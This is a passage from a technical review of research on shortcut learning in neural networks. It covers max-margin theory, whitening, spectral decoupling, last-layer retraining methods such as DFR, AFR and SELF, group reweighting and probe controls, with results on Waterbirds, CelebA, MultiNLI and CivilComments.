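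Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, prove a similar result for random noise. In their setup, the core feature always equals the label and, unlike in the 2020 analysis by Sagawa and colleagues, the model can have fewer parameters than examples. The maximum-margin classifier almost certainly relies more on the proxy than on the core feature if three conditions hold: fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions, the proxy's values are large enough, and there are enough noise coordinates for that number of exceptions. The classifier then does no better than guessing on new exceptions.

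The proof constructs a classifier that memorizes the exceptions. Its noise weights are a multiple of the sum of the exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by that exception's label. With k exceptions and d noise coordinates, an exception's own noise then raises its signed score by an amount proportional to d. The effect on any majority example is random, with a typical size proportional to $\sqrt{kd}$. For 10 exceptions and 300 noise coordinates, d is 300 and $\sqrt{kd}$ is about 55, so the classifier can correct the exceptions with little effect on the majority examples.

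Puli and colleagues also trained such a model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each, so it had fewer parameters than examples. The core feature always agreed with the label, while the proxy agreed with it 90% of the time but was ten times as large. The training loss fell to around $10^{-9}$, but accuracy stayed below 40% on test data where the proxy agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

### Variance and the size of the weights

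The example can be extended to representations with many correlated entries. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, do this by describing the representation with uncorrelated directions, the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the data along direction k. Multiply the classifier's weight along that direction by the standard deviation $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$ and call the result $v_k$. It measures how much the score changes when the input moves one standard deviation in that direction. For the maximum-margin classifier, the quantity to minimize is then

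$$\lVert w\rVert^2=\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

Because each term in the sum is divided by $\lambda_k$, a direction with variance 25 needs only 1/25 of the squared weight that a direction with variance 1 needs for the same effect on the score. An ordinary penalty on squared weights contains the same sum, so it also favours high-variance directions, even if training stops before the margin is as large as possible, as it may for real last layers.

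This formula is exact for linear classifiers, but it explains reliance on a proxy only if the proxy has high variance in the representation. There is some evidence that easy features have high variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to output several independent features separately, so that no feature could replace another. In the simplest experiment, the easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on.

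The network learned both features perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the representation. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network's accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. The hard feature needed at least four directions. The difference in variance shrank but didn't disappear when they trained the network on the hard feature first.

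They then fitted new classifiers to these representations, using labels that both features predicted equally well. When the features were only weakly related to the label, the classifiers relied on them about equally. When both were strongly related to it, the classifiers mostly used the easy one. This is close to the third premise, since the network had learned both features but the new classifier made little use of the harder one.

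Easy features don't always have the most variance, though. In residual networks trained on images of single objects, shape accounted for more variance than color, although color was easier and the networks learned it first. With three objects in each image and only two classes per property, color and texture accounted for more variance than shape. Researchers therefore have to measure a particular proxy's variance for each kind of network and task.

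The length of the representation vector can also matter. *SpurAudio* (2026) studies sound classification with only a few labelled examples per class, and finds that the vector's length mostly reflects background noise while its direction mostly reflects the sound to be classified. Classifiers based on plain dot products, which grow with length, relied more on the background than classifiers that compared only directions.

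### Whitening

If high variance is the problem, one remedy is to rescale the representation before fitting the last layer. Whitening rotates the data to uncorrelated directions and divides each by its standard deviation, so every direction has variance 1 and the $\lambda_k$ drop out of the sum above. This requires no group labels or knowledge of the proxy.

Whitening can't help with a perfect proxy. In the first two-feature example, the core feature and the proxy always change together, so the data vary along only one direction. Rescaling that direction leaves the weights at (1/26, 5/26).

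Holstege and colleagues prove that whitening helps in a linear model with an imperfect proxy and more noise coordinates than training examples. The core feature and the proxy have the same amount of noise, but the proxy is then multiplied by a constant. After whitening, the contributions of the two features approach values that don't depend on this constant as the numbers of examples and noise coordinates grow in a fixed ratio. If the proxy agrees with the label 90% of the time and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the core feature's contribution approaches 0.97 and the proxy's approaches 0.02. If the standard deviation is 1, they approach 0.40 and 0.24. When the core feature is noisy, the proxy adds useful information about the label, and whitening doesn't remove it.

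Whitening can also make memorization easier. When there are about as many noise coordinates as examples, the data have almost no variance in some directions. Whitening divides by the standard deviation in each direction, so it greatly enlarges the noise in these directions, and the classifier can use that noise to fit individual examples. In simulations, plain whitening performed poorly under these conditions. Holstege and colleagues therefore adjust the estimated variances before whitening.

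They tested the method on networks trained in the standard way, refitting the last layer on the original training data. They balanced the classes in the image datasets but used no group labels. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points compared with the unscaled representation. The gain on CelebA was also statistically significant, but the difference on MultiNLI was not.

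The Waterbirds result is good evidence for the third premise. Changing only the scale of the features led to weights that worked much better on the worst group. The images, the labels and the information in the representation stayed the same, and the refitting data still contained the correlation between bird and background.

The original DFR uses standardization, which scales each entry of the representation separately. This leaves the entries correlated, so some combinations of entries still have much more variance than others. On Waterbirds, standardization did 23.6 points worse than whitening, and therefore about 10 points worse than no scaling. On CelebA with a newer image network, standardization and whitening performed about equally.

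Holstege and colleagues tested this explanation by dividing the variance of each classifier's scores by the squared length of its weights, which gives a higher value when the classifier relies more on high-variance directions. Whitening lowered this value on all three datasets, but worst-group accuracy hardly changed on MultiNLI. Moving weight away from high-variance directions helps only if those directions encode the proxy, and they suggest that negation words, the proxy in MultiNLI, may not be a high-variance feature. They also suggest that a classifier may sometimes need these words to decide how two sentences relate.

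Whitening also improved DFR on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. This version of DFR used a penalty on squared weights instead of the original L1 penalty. DFR's balanced data already remove the reason to use the proxy, so whitening has less to correct. The results were similar for automatic feature reweighting, which refits the last layer with extra weight on held-out examples that the original network predicts poorly. NeuronTune, which removes entries that tend to be larger on misclassified examples, did 0.8 points worse with whitening on MultiNLI.

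### Uniform margins

As another remedy, Puli and colleagues propose changing the loss to encourage uniform margins, meaning equal signed scores on all examples. A classifier can achieve this by using only a perfect core feature, but if it also uses the proxy, it gives higher scores to examples where the proxy agrees with the label than to the exceptions.

They prove that this works in their linear model when it has fewer coordinates than training examples. Any classifier that gives every training example the same positive signed score must then put all its weight on the core feature. With more coordinates, equal scores don't guarantee this. In the table of exceptions above, every training example has a signed score of exactly 1, even in the rows where the proxy dominates. The majority examples there had no noise, so noise weights could correct the exceptions without changing the majority's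 scores. In the theorem, every example has random noise, so noise weights that corrected the exceptions would make the other scores unequal.

One of their losses adds a penalty on large scores to the logistic loss. For a signed score m, it is

$$\log(1+e^{-m})+\lambda m^2.$$

Unlike the ordinary logistic loss, this loss rises again beyond a certain score, so training pulls all the scores toward the same value. Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues had earlier proposed the same penalty, called spectral decoupling, for a different reason.

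Whitening has a closely related effect. Holstege and colleagues show that the maximum-margin classifier on whitened data minimizes the average squared score while keeping every signed score at or above 1. Scores higher than necessary increase that average. They also show that, for a linear classifier on centered data, spectral decoupling in this form is equivalent to whitening the data and applying an ordinary penalty on squared weights.

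Puli and colleagues trained whole networks with four losses of this type. The table gives worst-group accuracy for spectral decoupling, standard training and Just Train Twice. For the "without groups" columns, they chose the settings by validation accuracy averaged over the classes, so they used no group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Waterbirds, without groups | CelebA, without groups | CivilComments, without groups |
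|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.8% | 72.8% | 60.1% | 69.1% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7% | 75.2% | 69.9% | 71.7% | 53.3% | 53.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5% | 81.4% | 69.9% | 78.7% | 70.3% | 67.8% |

When group labels are unavailable for tuning, spectral decoupling loses less accuracy than Just Train Twice on CelebA and CivilComments. However, the results are averages over only two runs, and Just Train Twice scores 15 points lower on Waterbirds in this comparison than in its original paper. Spectral decoupling's 80.5% is also below the 85.5% that Idrissi and colleagues got from well-tuned standard training. Since all the layers were trained, the gains could come partly from better features.

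Uniform margins might explain why tuning helps standard training so much. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. In the best run, which used a high learning rate and a strong penalty, the loss was about 0.4 both on examples where the proxy predicted the label and on those where it didn't. Puli and colleagues think these settings keep the scores from growing, and so have an effect similar to the losses they propose. They base this on comparing the loss curves from two runs.

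### Adding a bird score and a background score

The two-feature example assumes that a score is the sum of a core part and a proxy part. Kirichenko and colleagues found this to be roughly true on Waterbirds by comparing a trained network's scores for one class on complete test images with its scores for the same birds and backgrounds shown separately.

The score for the complete image was more closely correlated with the bird's score than with the background's. In this network, the bird seems to have more influence overall, and the background decides the answer mainly when the bird's score is weak. This is consistent with the network getting most of the minority images right. Suppose a land background contributes −2 toward "waterbird", an easily recognized gull +3 and a partly hidden one +1. The network classifies the first gull correctly and the second incorrectly. The core feature can therefore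 have too little weight even when it has at least as much influence as the proxy.

These measurements come from a pretrained network and artificial images in which the bird and its background are easy to separate. They also don't show why the background contributes so much. Doubling an entry of the representation and halving its weight would leave every score unchanged, so a large contribution can come from large values, large weights or both.

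The linear theorems can't explain how a network learns to represent the bird and the background separately. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a small two-layer network in which both layers learn. The label depends on whether two inputs differ, which no linear function can compute, and a third input is the proxy. The network learns the proxy first and soon classifies the majority examples with high confidence, which slows further learning. If the minority's share of the data shrinks toward zero quickly enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the core feature without the proxy.

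In that extreme case, the network's first layer barely develops the core feature, so badly chosen last-layer weights don't fully explain the failure. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that there is still no theoretical justification for DFR's assumption that networks learn both features. However, they find preliminary evidence that when the share of exceptions stays constant, the network eventually learns the core feature too, using different units from those that represent the proxy. A new last layer could then use the core feature's units and ignore the proxy's.

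## Which data the last layer is retrained on

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) refits the last layer on held-out data in which every group is the same size. The gain in worst-group accuracy could come from the refitting, the balanced data, or both. If refitting alone were enough, researchers could repair a network without knowing anything about its proxy.

### An apparent free lunch

One result seemed to show that refitting the last layer is enough by itself. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) split an ordinary training set at random, so both parts were equally unbalanced by group. They trained a network on 95% of the data and refitted its last layer on the other 5%. They sampled the classes equally often in both stages but used no group labels, even to choose settings. The table compares the refitted network's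 worst-group accuracy with that of a network trained on the whole set, also with balanced classes.

| Dataset | Trained on everything | Trained on 95%, last layer refitted on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 72.4% |
| CelebA | 66.3% | 74.1% |
| CivilComments | 60.2% | 80.7% |
| MultiNLI | 67.4% | 64.4% |

LaBonte and colleagues called this a "free lunch" because the gains on CelebA and CivilComments required no extra data or labels, but they could not explain the gains. The held-out examples had to be new to the network, since refitting on examples it had already trained on changed worst-group accuracy by less than 2 points on every dataset.

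### Neural collapse

Hill and colleagues, a group that includes LaBonte, first suspected neural collapse. This is a tendency, late in training, for the representations of all training examples in a class to shrink toward the class average. Their hypothesis had three steps:

1. The training representations collapse. Most waterbirds are on water, so the waterbird average mainly reflects waterbirds on water, and the last layer learns to separate averages that differ in background as well as in bird.
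2. New examples don't collapse in this way. Waterbirds on land therefore lie far from the waterbird average, and the last layer misclassifies many of them.
3. Refitting on held-out, uncollapsed representations moves the last layer toward the maximum-margin boundary, which under some conditions also gives the best worst-group accuracy.

To test the first step, they measured

$$\mathrm{NC}_1=\frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

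where K is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the representations around their class averages, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class averages themselves, and † marks a pseudo-inverse. If the representation were a single number, with class averages at +1 and −1 and a variance of 0.25 within each class, the measure would be 0.125. Complete collapse would make it 0.

The measure fell in the first few passes and then stayed roughly constant, even when training lasted more than three times as long as usual. It also stayed within a factor of ten of its value on held-out data. These results are less decisive because Hill and colleagues apparently measured ResNet-50's output before the network averages it over 49 positions in the image. Their vectors have 100,352 entries, 49 times the 2,048 that the last layer receives. The averaged representation could be more collapsed.

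The third step did no better. After ten times the usual number of training steps, the refitted layer had not reached the maximum-margin boundary. The smallest margin in a group also predicted test accuracy on that group poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53. These correlations are weaker evidence than the boundary result, because they come from three training runs per dataset and the margin is calculated only from examples that the classifier gets right.

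### Varying the balance in both stages

Hill and colleagues then varied the group ratio, which is the size of a minority group divided by the size of the majority group in the same class. In Waterbirds it is about 0.05 for both kinds of bird. They tried ratios of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 for the first-stage data and, separately, for the held-out data, while keeping the classes equal and the total amount of data in each stage constant. For comparison, they ran standard training on the data from both stages together.

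Refitting clearly improved on standard training only when the held-out data had a higher group ratio than the training data, and it made the network worse when the ratio was lower. Worst-group accuracy after refitting was close to that of standard training on data with the same group ratio. The correlation between the two averaged 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, but only about 0.75 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI. The pattern also held for a Swin Transformer, a different kind of image network, on the two image datasets.

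When the four benchmarks kept their original imbalance and neither stage used class balancing, refitting the last layer did not reliably beat standard training on any of them.

The earlier gains came largely from a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes by sampling rare ones more often, which can sharply lower a network's worst-group accuracy over a long run on CelebA or CivilComments. Discarding examples from the common class avoids the problem on those datasets. Retraining the last layer roughly matched the best class-balanced network even when the starting network had been balanced badly, so its benefit was to undo damage from the first stage.

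Three combinations of balancing methods on CelebA and CivilComments beat every fully trained network by at least one standard deviation. Hill and colleagues suggest that in such cases it may matter which examples are in the held-out set.

### Balancing groups without group labels

Balancing the classes can also balance the groups, depending on the dataset. LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on half of each validation set, sampled in three ways. The table's last row gives the smallest group's share once the classes are equal, calculated from the group sizes in the validation sets. If the groups were equal, that share would be 17% in MultiNLI and 25% in the other datasets.

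| Held-out data | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Groups balanced | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |
| Smallest group's share with classes balanced | 25% | 3% | 19% | 0.7% |

In Waterbirds, half of the validation images of each kind of bird have the unusual background, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. In CivilComments, balancing the classes brings the groups fairly close to equal. On both datasets, class balancing does about as well as group balancing. MultiNLI's classes are equal from the start, so balancing them changes nothing. On CelebA, class balancing achieves more than two thirds of the gain from group balancing even though blond men remain rare, probably because it lowers the threshold for answering "blond".

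Automatic feature reweighting goes further by using the network's mistakes. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network on 80% of the training set and refit the last layer on the other 20%, giving example i the weight

$$\mu_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_j}}.$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the original network gives to the correct label, $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of examples in class y, and γ sets how much extra weight badly predicted examples get. With γ = 0, the method only balances the classes. With γ = 4.4, an example with probability 0.1 gets about 42 times the weight of one from the same class with probability 0.95. A penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one.

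Unlike Just Train Twice, automatic feature reweighting can use a fully trained network, because its weights depend on mistakes on new examples. On Waterbirds with γ = 4.4, landbirds on land get 23% of the total weight, landbirds on water 15%, and waterbirds on each background 31%. The method's worst-group accuracy was 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments.

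The CelebA result is about 6 points below DFR's. Most of the badly predicted blond people are women, because the dataset has far more blond women than blond men. A misclassified blond man and a misclassified blond woman have the same label and can have the same $\hat p$, in which case the formula gives them the same weight. Qiu and colleagues also trained a small neural network to choose weights from the original predictions and the label, but its weights didn't balance the groups either. When they used the true group labels to balance the weights, worst-group accuracy rose to 86%.

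### Selecting examples by disagreement

LaBonte and colleagues also propose selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which picks a small number of held-out examples and adjusts the existing last layer on them. The version that works best overall compares the trained network with a copy saved early in training and picks the examples on which their predicted probabilities differ most. Only those examples need labels, sometimes as few as 20.

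A simple model shows why disagreement can find minority examples. Suppose both networks compute α × core + β × proxy from the same features, with different weights but the same sum α + β. The difference between their scores is then

$$(\beta_1-\beta_2)\,(\text{proxy}-\text{core}).$$

Suppose each feature is +1 or −1, and one network weights the core feature 0.4 and the proxy 0.6, while the other reverses these weights. Both networks give a score of 1 to a majority example where core and proxy are both 1. If the proxy is −1 instead, as in a minority example, their scores are −0.2 and 0.2. The scores differ regardless of which network relies more on the proxy. This is useful on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy falls during training and an early network's errors are a poor guide to which examples are in the minority.

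| Selection of held-out examples | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Misclassified by the trained network | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
| Disagreement with the early network | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

Hill and colleagues say SELF balances groups implicitly, and selecting examples by disagreement raised the worst groups' share of the selected data from 7% to 24% on CivilComments. But on CelebA only about 2% of the selected portraits showed blond men, and worst-group accuracy was still 83.9%. Random selection reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.2% on CelebA, more than class-balanced refitting on the whole held-out set, though with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. LaBonte and colleagues tuned SELF's learning rate and number of examples for worst-group accuracy but used fixed settings for the whole-set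 refit, so tuning may explain part of the difference. Group balance seems to be the main influence on last-layer retraining, but not the only one.

Misclassified examples can also be too hard to be useful. On the two text datasets, the adjusted last layer still got more than 99% of them wrong. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that the network could not fit these examples without changing its features.

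*ShortcutProbe*, by Zheng, Ye and Zhang, uses the network's mistakes to look for the proxy itself. It collects held-out examples that belong to different classes but receive the same prediction, and searches for directions in the representation that could produce that shared prediction. It then refits the last layer so that it no longer uses those directions to predict the label.

### How much weight a rare class needs

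Reweighting held-out data also requires choosing how large the weights should be. The usual weight for a rare class is the ratio of the class sizes. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) shows that this weight is too small when the last layer has many features relative to the number of examples.

They analyze a linear classifier fitted with squared error to two classes that have normal distributions of the same shape around different centers. Let π be the rare class's share of the data, r = (1 − π)/π the ratio of the class sizes, and δ the number of features divided by the number of examples. The two classes have equal error rates when the weight on the rare class is

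$$\rho=r+(r-1)\,\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta},$$

provided that δ is less than 2π. If raising the weight always lowers the rare class's error and raises the other's, this weight also minimizes the error on the worse class. When the rare class makes up 20% of the data, the formula gives these weights:

| Features per example (δ) | Weight on the rare class |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 7 |
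| 0.3 | 13 |
| 0.4 or more | no finite weight equalizes the errors |

The extra weight compensates for overfitting. As an example's weight grows, the classifier fits that example more closely, including its noise, so the remaining error on the example shrinks. The smaller error partly offsets the larger weight, so doubling the weight less than doubles the example's influence on the boundary. This offset is larger when the classifier has more features it can use to fit the noise.

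In this model, weighting also gives a lower error than discarding data, because discarding leaves fewer examples for the same number of features. With δ = 0.2, a rare class making up 20% of the data, and class centers 4 standard deviations apart, the formulas give an error of about 5.5% for the best weight and 9.1% for discarding examples until the classes are equal. The original version of DFR reduces this extra error by averaging over ten balanced subsets.

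To apply the formula to a real network, one has to decide how many features to count. A ResNet-34 gives the last layer 512 numbers, so with 20 examples δ would be far above the limit. Stromberg and colleagues instead count the directions needed to capture 99% of the variance in the representation. They found 3 for recognizing straight hair in CelebA and 2 for telling trucks from airplanes. For straight hair with 20 examples, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3, while the class ratio is 3.8. The larger weight did much better on the worse class. With 1,000 examples the two weights are almost the same, and neither was the best. The theory covers rare classes, not groups defined by a proxy. Also, the directions they count could miss a core feature that accounts for little variance.

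This is consistent with the earlier result of Holstege and colleagues that the usual weights on small groups are too large when data are limited. Their weights minimize average loss on the test data, and a noisier fit raises that loss for every group. The weights of Stromberg and colleagues instead minimize the error of the class with the higher error.

### Why a few exceptions can be enough

All of these methods need some information about where the proxy fails. DFR gets it from group labels, class balancing from rare labels, automatic feature reweighting from mistakes, and SELF from disagreements. If the proxy never fails in the held-out data, that data doesn't contain the information they need.

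A small number of exceptions can be enough. Automatic feature reweighting refits the last layer on 20% of Waterbirds, which should contain only about 11 waterbirds on land. LaBonte and colleagues varied the number of minority examples in a small, class-balanced set while keeping its total size fixed. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 61.1% with about 2 blond men among 368 portraits, 78.2% with 23 and 88.7% with 92. Standard training without class balancing reached 44.1%.

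On Waterbirds, however, retraining on data with fewer than ten images from each minority group gave 73.6% accuracy, hardly better than the 72.4% from standard training. Accuracy rose to 90.4% when the groups were equal in size. Qiu and colleagues found that DFR did worse than standard training when it had only 5 group-labelled Waterbirds images. Automatic feature reweighting came close to its best result with those 5 images because it used them only to choose its settings.

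A small number of examples can be enough because the network already has features for recognizing a bird, and the new last layer only has to learn how much weight to give them.

### Whether equal groups are best

Hill and colleagues measure balance by how close the groups are to equal size, but equal groups don't always give the highest worst-group accuracy. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell as the group ratio approached 1. This fits Idrissi and colleagues' conjecture that balancing the groups in MultiNLI makes too little use of the common pairs.

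*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* learns the weights instead of fixing them in advance. The method sets aside 10% of the training data for refitting the last layer and half of the validation set, with group labels, as a target. It then repeatedly refits the layer and adjusts each example's weight according to its estimated influence on the target loss,

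$$I_i=-\nabla L_{\text{target}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on the example and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the refitting loss. A negative value means that more weight on the example should lower the target loss. Groups with a high target loss count for more in each update, much as in group DRO.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
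|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Learned weights | 92.9% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 71.7% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 70.0% |

The learned weights gave the groups unequal totals on all four datasets. This doesn't prove that the unequal totals caused the 3.8-point gain over DFR on MultiNLI, because the weights also differ within each group. The method also refits on more data: 20,617 sentence pairs, while a balanced subset of the MultiNLI validation set can contain at most 3,678. Holstege and colleagues likewise found that optimizing the group weights generally improved existing last-layer retraining methods, especially when data were scarce.

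On MultiNLI, a standard network with a new last layer fitted using learned weights scores slightly higher than group DRO. DFR's 3-point deficit to group DRO on this dataset had suggested that changing the last layer might not achieve as much as robust training of the whole network, but the deficit probably came from the data used for refitting, not from missing features.

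## When the core feature is weak or missing from the representation

Last-layer retraining can only reweight features that the earlier layers already compute. That is usually enough on the standard benchmarks, but researchers have found cases where the core feature is weak, mixed with the proxy, or absent. In judging these cases, it helps to separate three claims that are easy to confuse: that the core feature can be decoded, that training on the task produced it, and that the network's predictions depend on it.

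### Decodable, learned and used

A feature can be decodable even from an untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, passed images of objects with different shapes, textures and colors through networks with random weights. A linear classifier could decode the color perfectly from an untrained ResNet-50. They also used images of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. A linear classifier identified either letter with more than 60% accuracy from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

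A network can also learn a feature that its answers don't depend on. One set of Dominoes images placed a 7 or 9 below a 0 or 1 that perfectly predicted the label in training. A new last layer reached 99% accuracy, which is higher than features learned from zeros and ones alone allow. Yet the original network got every image in its worst group wrong. The core feature may have shifted the scores in that group, but never by enough to change an answer.

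Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, test dependence more directly by replacing one part of each input with the same part of a randomly chosen example, so that part no longer carries information about the label. If the scores stay the same, the network isn't using that part.

However, such a result is weak evidence about what the representation encodes. With two classes, the answer depends on a single weighted sum of the entries of z, so only changes along one direction can affect it. In a ResNet-50, the 2,047 directions perpendicular to that one could encode the core feature without affecting any answer.

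### Controls for probes

A probe is a classifier fitted to a frozen representation, so last-layer retraining trains a probe. A probe with high accuracy may be reading out a feature already in the representation, or it may have learned the task on its own.

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to tell these apart in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, the control task gives each distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Because the labels are random, only the probe itself can learn them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For labelling parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

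*Refit the Probe* (2026) applies the idea to networks trained on tasks such as parity (whether a count is odd or even). Probes for parity scored at least 99.97% with the real labels and between 49.8% and 50.2% when the labels were shuffled across sequences.

Control tasks can mislead, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that scores 74% on a control task, only 20 points below its score on the real task. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it would be the worst of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggest the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain anything relevant to random labels. For example, a representation that records which word it came from makes any fixed assignment of labels to words easier to learn.

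With deep feature reweighting, there is less concern that the probe has memorized its answers, because accuracy is measured on images that the new last layer has never seen. The more serious concern is that general-purpose features may be enough to approximate the core feature. Testing for that requires a baseline network that could not have learned the core feature from the task, such as an untrained network or one with only general pretraining.

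For Dominoes, Kirichenko and colleagues used networks trained on zeros and ones alone as a stricter baseline. The gain in decoding accuracy over this baseline estimates what training on complete images added. For cars and trucks, the gain is about 29 percentage points when the digit agrees with the label in 95% of training images, 20 points at 99% and less than one point at 100%.

None of these controls tests whether the network uses the feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, also urges caution in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network.

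### Networks that ignore the harder feature

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. In one of their artificial datasets, any one input is enough to determine the label. A single threshold separates the classes on one input, while positive and negative examples alternate in five bands along each of the others.

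Networks trained on these data used only the simple input. Randomizing it reduced their performance to chance, while randomizing all the banded inputs left their scores essentially unchanged, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple input. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple input, the networks learned the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy.

The result was the same for images like those in Dominoes, where a car or truck appeared below a digit that always matched it. Four standard image networks, including a ResNet-50, ignored the vehicle, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

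For a network with one hidden layer, they also prove that training favors a simple input over one with three bands. The weights on the simple input become larger by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs, while the weights on the banded input stay close to their small random starting values. The hidden layer has barely developed the harder feature, so the last layer isn't the main problem here. But the proof covers only a small, fixed number of training steps.

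Networks can rely on an imperfect proxy even when other features predict the label perfectly. Shah and colleagues made the simple input ambiguous in 10% of examples, so it could predict the label with at most 95% accuracy. The other inputs, now with seven bands each, still predicted the label perfectly. Networks reached about 95% test accuracy and fell to chance when the simple input was randomized, so they were ignoring the better features. Their training accuracy was above 98%, which suggests that they had memorized many of the ambiguous examples. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight penalty didn't help.

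In their abstract, Kirichenko and colleagues present their findings as contrary to earlier work, but they are more conciliatory in their detailed discussion. They agree that networks rely entirely on the digit in Dominoes when the digit always matches the label, and that researchers can construct data in which a network suppresses a predictive feature. They dispute the inference that a network doesn't represent a feature because it ignores it. They point out that Shah and colleagues considered only a perfect proxy in the Dominoes images and looked only at the network's own answers.

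They conclude that the core feature is decodable if the proxy is imperfect or if the two features differ less in difficulty than digits and vehicles do. Cars and trucks with a perfect digit proxy meet neither condition. The seven-band data would be a hard test of the claim about imperfect proxies, but Shah and colleagues measured only which inputs the networks used, not what a new last layer could recover.

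### Features that training suppresses

Training can leave a feature harder to decode than it was in the untrained network. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify images by shape, texture or color, the chosen feature became easier to decode and the irrelevant ones became harder, though decoding accuracy for them stayed above chance.

They then made two features predict the label equally well. The networks favored color over shape and shape over texture, and the same ranking holds for how well these features can be decoded from untrained networks. AlexNet favored color over shape so strongly that a linear classifier recovered shape less well from two of its upper layers after training than before.

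This is a problem even for the weaker claim that training preserves an existing core feature. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports a similar result for images that pair each of ten digits with one of ten kinds of object. The network seemed to lose some of its initial random features during training, though the paper presents this evidence as tentative.

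Hermann and Lampinen found a clearer failure when the easy feature was imperfect. They gave a small network 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. The network could compute the easy feature as a weighted sum of 16 inputs, but the hard feature required a nonlinear combination of the other 16. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, yet the network preferred the easy feature even when that feature agreed only 80% of the time.

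The hard feature could be reliably decoded only when the network was using it. Nonlinear classifiers did little better than linear ones, so the network hadn't stored the feature in a more complicated form. The individual inputs that make up the feature could still be decoded with around 80% accuracy, but the network hadn't combined them, so a new last layer would have had almost nothing to reweight.

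Unlike in the benchmarks, the network in this example had only 256 training examples, and even the better feature was wrong 10% of the time. Ye and colleagues argue that this sort of noise, called non-realizable noise, matters in general. It is the variation in the label that a feature can't account for, however well the network extracts it. For example, if two doctors would label the same blurred scan differently, no feature of the scan can account for the disagreement.

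A small regression shows why such noise can favor a proxy. Let the label be y = c + e, where c is the core feature and e is noise with variance $\sigma_c^2$. Let the proxy p equal the label plus separate noise with variance $\sigma_p^2$. If both kinds of noise are normally distributed, the best prediction of the label is

$$\hat y=\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_p^2}\,c+\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_p^2}\,p.$$

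With $\sigma_c^2=1$ and $\sigma_p^2=0.25$, the core feature gets a weight of 0.2 and the proxy 0.8. Swapping the variances swaps the weights. In a deep network, a low weight can also leave the feature underdeveloped, because it weakens the training signal to the earlier layers, as in Springer and colleagues' formula.

Low noise in the core feature isn't enough to make a network prefer it. In Hermann and Lampinen's 32-input example, the network preferred the easy feature even though it was wrong twice as often as the hard one.

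### Mixed features and discarded features

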